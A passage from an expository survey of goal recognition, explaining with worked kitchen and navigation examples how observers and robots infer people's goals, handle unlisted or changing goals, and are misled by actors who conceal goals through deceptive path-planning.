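Suppose a cook has taken six steps that match no stored plan. The shortest plan for soup takes 10 steps, the nearest stored soup plan is one step away, and seven steps remain from there, so soup scores 10/(6 + 1 + 7), or 0.71. The shortest plan for eggs takes eight steps, the nearest stored plan is three steps away, and nine remain, so eggs score 8/(6 + 3 + 9), or 0.44. Normalising these scores gives soup a probability of 0.62 and eggs 0.38. If we then add one recording of this cook making eggs that begins with exactly these six steps, eggs score 1 and their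 probability rises to 0.58. This one recording makes eggs the likelier goal even if the cook takes that route only once in a hundred mornings, because the algorithm ignores frequency.

The researchers tested the algorithm by leaving out each of the 14 arm movements in turn, using it as the observation, and filling the library with a random 10, 6 or 3 of the others. They did this 20 times for each movement and library size, which makes 840 problems, although they report nearly 800. Even with three stored movements, the times when the algorithm settled on the correct target tracked people's response times.

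This is evidence about how onlookers think, not about accuracy, and every problem reuses the same 14 movements. When the observed movement was missing from the library, the hybrid converged on the right target sooner than an idealised recogniser that had only the library. But a library can also slow recognition. In one example with a complete library, the hybrid took longer than the purely planner-based algorithms because stored curves towards both targets kept matching the observed movement.

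*Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* combines habit and planning in another way. In its opening example, someone drinks two beers in front of the television and gets up. The possible goals are to make a meal, watch television, take a shower or use the toilet. Two planning-based recognisers could not distinguish between the toilet and the shower until the person was standing by the toilet. The beers hardly affected their estimates, because drinking beer is not a necessary step towards any of the goals and so counts equally against all four.

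The remedy is a second model that learns how often each fact about the home is true when people pursue each goal. With this model, the recogniser ranked using the toilet as the most likely goal after one step, narrowly ahead of making a meal (0.32 to 0.29). The researchers set the model's probabilities by hand, so the example only illustrates the idea.

They then used recordings of people cooking one of five dishes, which ran from an average of 58 actions for a sandwich to 111 for brownies. The Ramírez–Geffner formula became less accurate once it had seen more than a fifth of the actions. The combined recogniser did better than planning or learning alone, especially early on, and needed few training recordings. In one version, the learned model's share of the final estimate is

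w = 0.5 / (1 + exp(0.15 × (t − 4n − 2.5)))

where n is the number of training recordings and t the number of actions observed so far. With five recordings, habit counts for 48% of the estimate at the start, 25% after about 22 actions and almost nothing after 60. This suits a kitchen, where the first actions rarely settle the dish but the last ones do. The researchers chose the constants by searching for the values that worked best, so another kitchen may need different ones.

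### GRAIL: a learned policy for each goal

GRAIL, a method by Elhadad and colleagues, needs neither a planner nor a hand-written library. For each goal, it learns a policy from recordings of an actor pursuing that goal, including any detours. It then checks which policy best predicts what the actor is doing now.

The researchers tried three ways of learning the policies. Behavioural cloning learns to give the recorded action in each recorded situation. Generative adversarial imitation learning trains the policy against a second network, which tries to distinguish its behaviour from the recordings. The third method works similarly but also learns a reward function. To score goal g, GRAIL compares the policy's output in each situation s with the action a that the actor took:

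score(g) = −(1/T) × Σ ‖π_g(s) − a‖²

The sum runs over the T observed actions, and the goal with the highest score wins.

The person who likes to walk to the grocery through the park starts north, although the grocery is to the north-east. Work, the other possible destination, is to the south-east. Today the person walks east. A shortest route to either place can start that way, so route length alone can't show where the person is going. Suppose the policy learned from past trips to the grocery gives north a probability of 0.9 and east 0.1, while the policy for work gives east 0.8 and south 0.2. If the observed step is coded as 1 for east and 0 for the other directions, its squared differences from each policy add up to 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 for the grocery and 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 for work. GRAIL selects work because its total is smaller.

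These scores are not probabilities, but Bayes' rule with equal priors would convert them. The probability of work would be 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89. A robot could compare that probability with a threshold for acting. Elhadad and colleagues leave calibrated scores to future work.

In a test of the park example on a small grid, a simulated actor always started north for one goal and east for the other. The recognisers were scored by F1, which is 1 when every answer is right and falls with false alarms and misses. After 20% to 40% of each path, all versions of GRAIL scored 1. GRAQL, which learns optimal behaviour for each goal by trial and error, scored between about 0.3 and 0.5.

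The perfect score depends on a perfectly regular habit. Suppose the person made equally many trips to work and to the grocery, always starting east for work, but starting north on nine of every ten grocery trips and east on the tenth. The first step could then identify at most 95% of the destinations. The baseline's low score may also be due more to GRAQL than to the rationality assumption. A first step north leads away from work, so the Ramírez–Geffner formula would favour the grocery. The two destinations would tie only after a first step east, and by guessing in those cases the formula should be right about three times in four overall.

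In another test, the actor made pointless half-turns before each action. The table gives F1 scores for some of the conditions.

| Actor's behaviour | Possible goals | Path observed | GRAQL | GRAIL, cloning | GRAIL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-turns | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Half-turns | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Half-turns | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Optimal | 2 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
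| Optimal | 4 | 10% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Optimal | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

When the actor behaved optimally, GRAQL beat cloning in all nine conditions, and it beat every version of GRAIL when there were two or four goals. This is to be expected, because GRAQL had trained at length and GRAIL had only seven recordings per goal to learn from. Each score is an average of ten runs, which varied a good deal.

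GRAIL's advantage over another baseline reached about 0.4 on a simulated robot arm with random errors. The researchers invented all the biases and errors in these tests, so the results show that GRAIL can learn a habit present in its recordings, but not that people's habits are regular enough to learn from seven examples.

A learned recogniser can also reintroduce the rationality assumption through its training data. *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (2022) trains a neural network on solved recognition problems and notes that a planner can generate them when real ones are scarce. A network trained on planner-generated problems learns how planners usually behave rather than how people do.

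Experiments with people provide some evidence on a related task, altering an environment to make goals easier to infer, for instance by blocking a shared path. In *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024), online workers navigated to assigned goals, which were easier to infer in environments designed with a model learned from human behaviour than in those designed for actors who take shortest paths.

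### Language models as recognisers

Large language models learn from many descriptions of people cooking, shopping and travelling, so they might capture how people usually behave without needing any recordings of the actor. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, from May 2026, tested four models on standard planning problems without giving them any solved examples. Each model received the possible actions, the candidate goals and some of the actions from a plan.

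The study compared them with a method based on landmarks, which are steps that every plan for a goal must include. If soup always requires filling a pot, then filling a pot is a landmark for soup. The method favours the goal with the largest share of its landmarks already observed. Wasted steps don't make it less accurate unless they are landmarks for another goal.

| Recogniser | Correct, 10% of actions seen | Correct, 30% seen | Correct, all seen | Goals returned, 10% seen | Goals returned, all seen |
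|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 59% | 99% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 69% | 97% | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 37% | 79% | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 32% | 45% | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 25% | 0.1 | 0.3 |

An answer counts as correct if the true goal is among those the recogniser returns, so the last two columns help explain the accuracy figures. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, was the most accurate at 10% partly because it named almost five goals at a time. GPT-5.4's accuracy dipped at 30% as it began to name fewer goals.

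The researchers interpret GPT-4o's flat accuracy as a failure to use new evidence. That is a little harsh, because it kept the same accuracy while naming fewer than half as many goals, and its average precision doubled from 16% to 32%. The number of goals it named also makes its best result less impressive than it looks. GPT-4o was always correct on problems set on a campus, but these had only two possible goals, and it usually returned both when it saw a tenth of the actions.

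The prompt may have hurt the models' performance, because it asked for scores before reasoning and did not mention that actions could be missing from the sequence. Some models took the gaps to mean that a plan was impossible, and Qwen 3.5-9B often gave no answer. More capable models have come out since, so the figures do not show what language models can do now.

A more basic limitation is that planning software, not people, produced the plans. The other three domains involve stacking blocks, routing delivery trucks and moving containers with dock robots, where knowing how people usually behave is of little use. The study therefore does not show whether language models can use that knowledge to recognise a person's goal.

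### Tests on people's own activity

Researchers who record people doing an assigned task know the goal but lose some of the natural behaviour. They can keep that behaviour by recording whatever people happen to do, but then they don't know the goal.

In *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* (2024), people looked at records of users carrying out assigned tasks on a website or a phone and described what each user was trying to do. Their descriptions fully matched the assigned task in 80% of the web sessions and 76% of the phone sessions. Two people describing the same phone session agreed 94% of the time, so they must often have agreed on a description that was incomplete or wrong.

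Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models, Big Results*, gave the same kind of problem to language models. One model summarised each screen and action, and a second inferred the user's intent from the summaries. The researchers scored the inferred intent by comparing its facts with those in the assigned task. On web sessions, a small model working this way reached an F1 of 0.75, and a much larger model given the whole session at once reached 0.73. On phone sessions, both scored about 0.63.

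Some of the errors were unavoidable. If the task is to delete all emails from a certain sender and there are none, the user searches, finds nothing and stops. No model of efficiency or habit could recover the word "delete" from those actions, although the user did nothing wrong. Cohen and colleagues also caution that real users move between several apps and change their goals as they go, which the assigned tasks did not capture.

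In *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) collected 3,477 recordings from 348 people wearing smart glasses. The task was to infer what the wearer would want a digital assistant to do. For instance, someone holding an item over a recycling bin might want to look up whether it is recyclable. With four options to choose from, people were right 93% of the time and the best model 84%. When models had to propose a goal without options, it was relevant only 55% of the time. The participants acted out 165 prepared scenarios, which probably made their goals easier to recognise than in daily life.

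In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) studied natural behaviour, using screenshots from a month of ordinary phone use by 20 people. A language model turned the screenshots into descriptions of about 360,000 actions. Their program, LongNAP, looks at a person's last 16 actions, retrieves notes it made on similar occasions and predicts the next eight actions. Another language model scores each prediction from 0 to 1 by its similarity to what the person did.

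Only 17% of the predictions scored 0.5 or more, the level at which they were mostly right. The share was 26% among the tenth of cases in which LongNAP was most confident. These figures are low, but predicting eight actions on a phone is much harder than choosing between three dishes. The study provides no direct evidence about goals, because nobody knew why the 20 people had picked up their phones.

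The LongNAP results do show how much habits differ from person to person. Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate version of LongNAP for each person on their first two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth week. They trained another version on ten people and tested it on five others. For those five, the average score was about 0.38 with the versions trained on their own data and 0.26 with the version trained on other people's.

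### People as followers of scripts

Some behaviour is so routine that an observer can predict it without knowing the person's goal. A driver who sees someone step onto a pedestrian crossing can expect them to cross without knowing where they are going. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) represents such routines as short computer programs. Its method, ROTE, uses a language model to write many programs that might have produced the observed actions, then uses Bayes' rule to weigh them against each other, favouring shorter ones.

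Each program predicts one action for the next step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the others. If there are six possible actions and ε is 0.1, a correct prediction has a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.02, so one wrong prediction reduces a program's weight 45-fold relative to one that predicted correctly. In one example, a robot picks up a toy in a bedroom. It may be tidying the room or putting toys on chairs in the living room, and the programs for both behaviours keep some weight until the robot puts the toy on a chair.

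To test ROTE on human behaviour, Jha and colleagues asked ten people to act out ten scripts, such as patrolling clockwise, in a grid game. Overall, ROTE predicted their next moves about as well as 25 human observers did, though the observers were better at predicting patrols and tasks with a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The test shows that ROTE can recover scripts people have been told to follow, but it doesn't show that people normally follow scripts.

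Scripts have an advantage in new surroundings. After observing a scripted agent for 20 steps, ROTE predicted its moves in a different layout less accurately than in the original, but more accurately than the rival methods did. Unlike a record of the squares the agent visited, a rule such as "turn right at the wall" still applies when the wall has moved.

ROTE predicts actions without modelling goals. A builder could attach goals to scripts, much as a plan library does, but should be careful, because a person can follow a script out of habit without having the goal attached to it. For example, a cook who habitually fills the kettle is following a script for making tea but may not want any. The script may correctly predict that the cook will switch the kettle on, but the robot may still be wrong to fetch a cup.

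### Data, new situations and changing habits

This approach needs many recordings with known goals. GRAIL used seven per goal on its small grid and 150 per goal for the robot arm. Even at seven per goal, a kitchen with 20 dishes would need 140 recordings, and the results from phone use suggest that another person's recordings are a poor substitute for the person's own.

Small samples also produce false certainties. If a cook has made eggs on ten mornings and never taken down the stockpot, the simple estimate of that action's likelihood is zero. Taking down the stockpot once would then rule out eggs as firmly as the strict optimality test of 2009 would. A common correction is to add one imaginary case with the action and one without it. The estimate becomes 1/12, or about 0.08, so taking down the stockpot counts against eggs but leaves them possible.

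Planning-based recognition has an advantage in new situations. If the stockpot moves to a shelf beside the stove, a cost-based recogniser needs only the new location to calculate that taking the pot is no longer a detour. A model learned from past mornings can't account for the new layout until it has data from mornings there. Elhadad and colleagues did not test GRAIL in changed environments.

Habits can also change while the kitchen stays the same. Suppose the cook took the stockpot on 30 of 100 egg mornings, then bought a better frying pan and stopped. Twenty egg mornings later, the full record still puts the probability of taking the stockpot at 30/120, or 0.25. Using only recent mornings would correct this sooner, but too short a window can miss an existing habit. A cook who still takes the stockpot on 30% of egg mornings has about a one in six chance of leaving it on the shelf five mornings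 in a row. For twenty mornings in a row, the chance is less than one in a thousand.

A builder can check whether habits are stable enough by training on older recordings and testing on newer ones, as Shaikh and colleagues did with phone use. Mixing old and new recordings at random would hide a change in habits, because the training data would already include the new habit. If the learned model does worse than a planner on the newest recordings, it should have less weight in the combined estimate until the cook has settled into the new routine.

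## Goals missing from the observer's list

A cook who has made only eggs, potatoes and soup for months decides one morning to make pancakes. The robot has a planner and a hundred recordings of this cook, but it uses them only to compare the three dishes on its list. Such a list is closed, meaning the observer assumes the true goal is on it. An open list allows for goals nobody has written down.

Closed lists are still the standard formulation, according to Elhadad and colleagues, who say that open ones need extra tools, such as ways to detect novelty and generate new hypotheses. *WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026) presents a recogniser that learns how people and vehicles move and keeps considering several destinations while a path is ambiguous. This guards against choosing too early between two listed exits from a road junction, but the last step still divides all the probability among the listed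 destinations.

### What normalisation hides

Suppose the robot distinguishes 20 actions, and the cook takes flour, milk, an egg and sugar. Taking flour, milk or sugar has a probability of 0.01 under each listed dish. Taking an egg has a probability of 0.4 if the dish is fried eggs and 0.01 if it is potatoes or soup. With equal priors, the flour and milk leave each dish with a probability of one third, because they are equally unlikely under all three. The egg then raises the probability of fried eggs to 0.4/0.42, or 0.95, and the sugar doesn't change it. The robot is then almost certain of the wrong dish, although three of the four actions were unlikely for someone making fried eggs.

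Now add a fourth hypothesis, "other", with a prior of 0.1, which leaves 0.3 for each listed dish. The robot does not know what the other dish might be, so it gives all 20 actions the same probability, 0.05. After all four actions, the scores are

eggs: 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁷

other: 0.1 × 0.05⁴ = 6.25 × 10⁻⁷

Potatoes and soup score 3 × 10⁻⁹ each. Dividing by the total gives "other" a probability of 0.83.

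| Latest action | Eggs, closed list | Eggs, with "other" | "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Takes flour | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Takes milk | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Takes an egg | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Takes sugar | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

The result depends on the prior and on how finely the robot divides up actions. If "other" starts at 0.01, it reaches only 0.31 after the sugar, though one more action that fits none of the dishes would raise it to 0.69. With 100 possible actions, the flat likelihood would be 0.01, and taking flour would no longer count in favour of "other". A builder can reduce this problem by replacing the flat likelihood with the frequency of each action across all the recordings.

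The calculation also needs a likelihood for each action under "other". The Ramírez–Geffner formula has only two outcomes, so a flat likelihood would be one half. A listed goal that requires no detour has the same likelihood, so "other" would rank first whenever the actor made even the smallest detour.

Even without an "other" hypothesis, the robot could notice that something is wrong by checking the total probability of the observed actions under the closed list, which is the number it divides by when normalising. Here that total is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, while a cook who picked actions at random would produce the same sequence with a probability of 6.25 × 10⁻⁶. The sequence is therefore about 45 times less probable under the three dishes than under random choice, but normalisation discards that information. The robot needs the comparison with chance because any long sequence has a low probability,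 even when the true goal is on the list.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, demonstrated the effect with a simulated robot arm that helps its user reach things. The arm's software listed two goals, and the researchers moved the arm along the best path towards a third. The software's probability for one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1. An assistant that shared control according to this probability would have taken over completely and steered to the wrong place.

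### Beta as an alarm

The "other" hypothesis gives every action the same probability, as the Boltzmann model does when beta is zero, so it is equivalent to a random actor. An observer can get a more graded warning by inferring beta as it watches. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) developed this method in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* for a small drone that has to avoid a person walking in the same room. They reinterpreted beta as the drone's confidence in its model of the person.

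Suppose a person on a grid can step in four directions and the only listed goal is straight ahead. A step in any other direction adds 2 to the length of the journey. If beta is 2, the person steps ahead with probability 0.948 and in each other direction with probability 0.017. If beta is 0, every direction has probability 0.25. The observer starts with even odds between the two values. One sideways step makes a beta of 0 about 14 times as likely as a beta of 2, which raises its probability to 0.94. Each later step towards the goal divides those odds by about 3.8, so two such steps bring them back to even.

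Confidence can therefore recover, unlike Masters and Sardina's rationality measure, which cannot recover while the observer keeps the whole history. Fisac and colleagues' drone uses about ten values of beta and also moves its estimate slightly back towards uniform between observations, so that old evidence fades.

Tests of the method replayed 48 recorded walks by 16 people to a simulated drone. In one setting, people walked to two listed goals and then to an unlisted one. The drone that inferred beta kept about the same distance from people as drones with beta fixed at 0.05 or 10, but finished several seconds sooner than either. In another setting, where people walked round a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map, inferring beta made flights both safer and faster. Because the walks were recorded, the tests do not cover people who change course in response to the drone.

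*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea from places to preferences. Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee, and the robot inferred what they cared about from a list containing efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right preference with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept it away from their own bodies, a preference not on the list, the robot spread its probability over all the listed preferences and put most of it on the lowest values of beta.

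A builder still has to decide how low beta must be before it counts as a warning. Bobu and colleagues addressed this using people's physical corrections to the arm's movement. They told people what to correct, so they knew each time whether the robot's list covered it. They then measured how beta was distributed when the list covered the correction and when it didn't, which let the robot turn a new estimate of beta into a probability that its list was adequate.

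Zurek and colleagues estimate a separate beta for each listed goal:

β = tk / (2(λ + extra cost))

Here t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of dimensions in the user's input, and λ is a positive constant that keeps beta finite. The extra cost is the cost so far plus the lowest possible remaining cost, minus the lowest possible cost from the start. With two dimensions, ten steps and λ at 1, an extra cost of 1 gives a beta of 5, and an extra cost of 19 gives 0.5. The formula includes t because small errors add up over a long movement. If beta is below a threshold for every listed goal, the software classifies the true goal as missing from the list. In the test with the third goal, beta stayed low for both listed goals.

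*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes a later method for keeping robots at a safe distance, which also updates beta with Bayes' rule. Its designers choose the lowest permitted value of beta according to how wide a range of human movements they want to guard against.

### What a low beta can mean

These experiments produced low values of beta for different reasons. Some walkers were heading for a place that was missing from the drone's list of goals. Those who avoided the coffee had a listed goal, but the drone's model assigned the wrong penalty to their route. Zurek and colleagues add that a very clumsy user pursuing a listed goal may also appear to have an unlisted one.

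The costs can be wrong even when the list and the map are complete. Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table. The robot summed the cup's distance from the table along the path, so the best movement by that measure was straight down and then along the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is a sensible way to carry coffee, and the robot found no clear explanation for any single demonstration. It identified the right preference only after combining all 12.

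An observer can separate these causes only with further observations.

| Cause of the low beta | Same person, given a known goal | Other people in the same place | Where the person finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic actor | Beta is low again | Beta is usually high | Usually at a listed goal |
| Unlisted goal | Beta is high | Beta is high unless they share the goal | Somewhere not on the list |
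| Wrong costs | Beta is low wherever the wrong cost applies | Beta is low in the same way | At a listed goal |

The observer can also immediately treat the person's present position as a goal and check how efficiently they reached it. Someone who has walked ten metres and is ten metres from where they started has been heading somewhere, even if no listed goal lies in that direction. If they are only three metres away, they have probably been wandering, searching or avoiding something. The check can mislead if the person changed goals on the way, because two efficient journeys in different directions look like one inefficient journey.

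Sometimes the observer has no sign that a goal is missing from its list. When Bobu and colleagues changed the starting position, some of the paths that kept the coffee away from the person's body also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that people were protecting the laptop. Adding goals to the list can make such errors more likely, because a longer list is more likely to contain a wrong goal that happens to fit. Bobu and colleagues expect that only much more varied behaviour will reveal the error, since a wrong goal may fit each action separately but is unlikely to fit all of them.

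### Proposing new goals

People can infer a goal that nobody has suggested to them. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* reports that Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka found this in 2014. When a movement followed a direct path to a place onlookers might not have considered, they inferred that the place was a new goal. The efficiency of the movement outweighed their earlier idea of what the goals were. The rationality assumption can therefore help an observer add goals to the list as well as rank those already on it, provided that the movement is efficient.

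In a kitchen, there are too many possible goals for an observer to test them all in this way. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, suggest that people use what an actor has already achieved to think of a few likely goals, then reject those that would make the actor's behaviour irrational. For example, people who see someone boil a kettle think of making tea as a possible goal.

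One test of this used a game in which an actor stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. The word could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks allowed, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities. Suppose the actor puts "i" on top of "nk". An onlooker may think of "pink". If the actor then puts "t" on top of the "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because the actor would have to take the "t" off again to use the "p".

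The researchers' program follows the same two steps. It proposes words from the letters already stacked, using statistics about which letters tend to occur together. It then weights each word by

P(word and observed actions) / Q(word)

where Q is the probability of proposing that word. Dividing by Q stops a word from gaining weight merely because it comes to mind easily. After each action the program keeps only a few words, and proposes new ones.

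One hundred people each guessed the words in 8 of 16 scenarios. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how far the program's probabilities overlapped with these guesses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.33 to 0.36 for the full program, 0.31 for one that evaluated every possible word, and 0.30 to 0.32 for one that proposed words without checking them against the actions. The guesses of two groups of people overlapped by 0.44. The full program's advantage was small, but it achieved this with as few as two words at a time.

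Opening the list also makes the observer less certain of the goal. The full program gave the correct word an average probability of only 0.15 to 0.18. With hundreds of possible words, much of that uncertainty is justified, and a robot that considered every possible breakfast would often have to wait longer before it could help. The program's list is not completely open either, since it takes its words from a dictionary and would fail if the actor were spelling a surname.

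A language model can propose goals without a dictionary or a set of recipes. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had GPT-4o write 20 hypotheses about someone choosing between Chinese, Mexican and Japanese restaurants. The model also estimated how likely each action would be under each hypothesis, and the program used Bayes' rule to combine the estimates. One hypothesis was that the person would choose at random, much like the "other" hypothesis in the kitchen example.

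In one scenario the person walked towards the Japanese restaurant, saw that it was closed and went back to the Chinese one. The program gave a probability of 48% to the ranking that fitted best, which was Japanese food first, Chinese second and Mexican third. GPT-4o gave this ranking 1% when asked directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, the program gave 42% to three hypotheses about weak or random preferences. The language model's list of hypotheses therefore included explanations for behaviour that no firm preference would fit. But the model wrote the list before the person moved, and the program did not add to it when the behaviour looked odd.

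Research on "dynamic goal recognition" addresses a different part of the problem. "Dynamic" means that the observer receives a new list of goals for each task, though the actor's own goal may stay the same throughout. *ODGR* (Shamir, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) added such lists to the definition of goal recognition, and *General Dynamic Goal Recognition* (Elhadad and Mirsky, 2025) broadened it to allow the surroundings to change too.

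In a simulated maze with four rooms, Elhadad and Mirsky trained a single policy on random destinations. After about two million updates it was close to optimal for any destination in the maze, so a new one required no further training. A policy trained for just one destination took a few hundred thousand updates in one run and had not succeeded after two million in another. These results show how much training the policies needed, not how accurately they recognised goals. The method allows a goal such as making pancakes to be added with little extra training, but somebody still has to think of that goal first. And since the policy learns near-optimal routes, the method again assumes that the person being observed pursues each added goal rationally.

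### Several goals, and goals that change

Sometimes every goal is on the list but the actor wants two of them. If a cook makes eggs and soup together, about half the actions look wasted whichever dish the observer considers, and beta falls. Masters and Vered note that an observer could treat several goals as one combined goal if their order does not matter. "Eggs and soup" then becomes a separate entry on the list, and all the actions help achieve it.

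The list soon becomes long, because twenty dishes allow more than a million combinations. A limit of two dishes at a time reduces the number to 210. A combined goal can explain any action that either dish can, but Bayes' rule keeps this from giving it an unfair advantage if the likelihoods are right. For example, if a cook making both dishes works on each half the time, four egg steps in a row are only a sixteenth as likely as they would be from a cook making eggs alone.

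Goals that change need a different correction. Baker and colleagues allowed for them in their maze experiments by giving the actor a small probability of switching goals at each step. Suppose a cook is making one of three dishes and has a 0.05 probability of switching, split equally between the other two. Just before each new action, the observer's probability for any dish must then lie between 0.025 and 0.95. The lower limit lets the probability of eggs rise quickly when the cook gives up on soup, but the upper limit applies even if the cook never changes their mind.

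In 2003, Christopher Geib and Robert Goldman proposed a way to detect that an actor has abandoned a goal. The observer assumes the goal is still active and calculates the probability of seeing so many actions in a row that don't contribute to it. For instance, if half of a cook's actions would normally contribute to the soup, five unrelated actions in a row have a probability of 1/32, or about 0.03. When the probability falls below a chosen threshold, the observer concludes that the actor has abandoned the goal.

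Inferring from inaction that a person has abandoned a goal works best for tasks that need constant attention. Soup may simmer for half an hour while the cook does other things, so the observer should count inaction as evidence of giving up only when the soup needs something done. A cook who leaves to answer the phone may also come back, so it is safer to keep a goal that seems abandoned on the list with a low probability than to delete it.

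### Motives people cannot report

Asking the cook may not fill the gaps in the list, because people do not always know why they do things. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, yet none mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe the causes of their choices and offer a plausible explanation instead.

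Later critics narrowed this conclusion. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report what they are attending to during a task, but are much less reliable when they explain it afterwards. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the stockings' position may have mattered only indirectly, because shoppers may have looked from left to right and favoured the pair they saw last when they could find no difference. If so, the shoppers were right to say they had not chosen a pair for its position.

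The shoppers also knew that they were trying to pick the best pair. If they were wrong about anything, it was why they chose a particular one. A robot should therefore trust a cook who says they are making pancakes, but be more careful with the cook's explanation for taking the stockpot. A cook who reached for it out of habit may say that they were thinking of making soup later. If the robot adds this invented reason to its list of goals, it may start chopping onions for soup the next time the cook takes the stockpot.

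## Goals that people conceal

A cook baking a birthday cake for someone else in the house knows what the goal is and wants to keep it secret. If the robot tries to help by putting the cake tin on the table, it spoils the surprise. A concealed goal differs from one that is merely unlisted because adding cakes to the robot's list of possible goals would not solve this problem.

People conceal goals for many ordinary reasons. A patient may not want the neighbours to know which clinic they visit, and a new employee may be embarrassed to look up something basic. A buyer who strongly prefers one flat views others so that the seller won't hold out for more money. Card players hide their plans because the game depends on it, and shoplifters hide theirs to avoid arrest.

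All of these people can be fully rational. Suppose the cook assigns a cost of 1 to each step and 20 to a spoiled surprise. A four-step detour that lowers the chance of discovery from 0.5 to 0.1 is worth taking, because it adds 4 in steps but reduces the expected cost of a spoiled surprise from 10 to 2. An observer that counts only steps would treat the detour as wasted effort, because its cost model has no term for being discovered. Lowering beta would be the wrong correction, because it would model the detour as random when the cook is still sensitive to cost and chose the detour for its effect on the observer.

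### Hiding the real goal and showing a false one

Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, borrow two terms from the theory of military deception. Dissimulation hides the real goal, for example by making several goals look equally likely. Simulation makes a false goal look more likely than the real one. They call a step truthful if the observer gives the real goal a higher probability than any other goal, and deceptive otherwise. The last deceptive point on a path is the point after which every step is truthful. They measure how late it comes by the distance remaining, not by the number of deceptive steps, since an actor could add any number of those by walking in circles.

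The layout limits how close an actor can get to the goal before giving it away. Let a be the distance from the start to the real goal, b the distance from the start to a decoy, and c the distance between the two goals. Somewhere on the shortest route between the goals is a tipping point where an observer that ranks goals by cost difference finds them equally likely. Call its distance from the real goal r, so its distance from the decoy is c − r. Leaving out the distance walked so far, which is the same for both goals, the cost differences are r − a and (c − r) − b. Setting them equal gives

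r = (c + a − b) / 2

Within this distance, called the radius of maximum probability, the observer always ranks the real goal first, whatever route the actor took. If there are several decoys, the smallest radius applies. Beyond it, the observer may or may not rank the real goal first.

For example, suppose an actor on a grid can move one square up, down, left or right. The real goal, A, is seven squares to the right of the start and three up. The decoy, B, is one square to the right and seven up. Then a is 10, b is 8 and c is 10, so the radius is 6.

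| Route to A | Steps in total | Steps taken by the last deceptive point | Steps still to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right seven squares, then up three | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Up three squares, then right seven | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| To B first, then to A | 18 | 12 | 6 |

The first two routes are equally short, but the second stays on a shortest route to both goals for four steps. With beta at 1, the Ramírez–Geffner formula gives A a probability of 0.5 for those four steps and 0.81 one step later. The third route raises the probability of B above 0.999, but it takes eight more steps and gets the actor no closer to A in secret than the second route does. In this layout, an actor can therefore deceive as far as the radius allows without taking any extra steps, and no measure of efficiency would detect the deception.

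Concealing a goal can require a longer path. Masters and Sardina compared strategies on 50 problems set on maps from computer games, each with three decoys. The shortest paths had an average length of 215.9. Going to a decoy first raised the average to 375.2, an increase of 74%. Avoiding every location where the real goal would look most likely raised it to only 248.7, an increase of 15%. Both strategies were deceptive at every point tested up to the radius. The shortest paths were planned without regard to an observer, yet 40% of them were still deceptive halfway to the radius.

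The decoy route works better on a machine than on a person. A person who sees the actor reach B and walk on knows at once that B was not the goal. In the grid example, the cost-based observer still favours B for the next three steps, because it uses only the start and the current position. A builder can fix this by ruling out any destination the actor has reached and left, but there is no such simple fix for ambiguous routes.

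*Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) extends concealment from movement to planning problems in general. For example, a cook could hide the goal of making a cake by starting with the steps that it shares with pancakes and leaving the cake tin until last.

### What magicians know about observers

Masters, Smith and Kirley (2021) point out in *Extended Goal Recognition* that magicians deceive audiences who have bought tickets to be deceived and who can often clearly see the actions that matter. This contradicts a common assumption in artificial intelligence research that deception requires an observer who cannot see everything and does not expect a trick.

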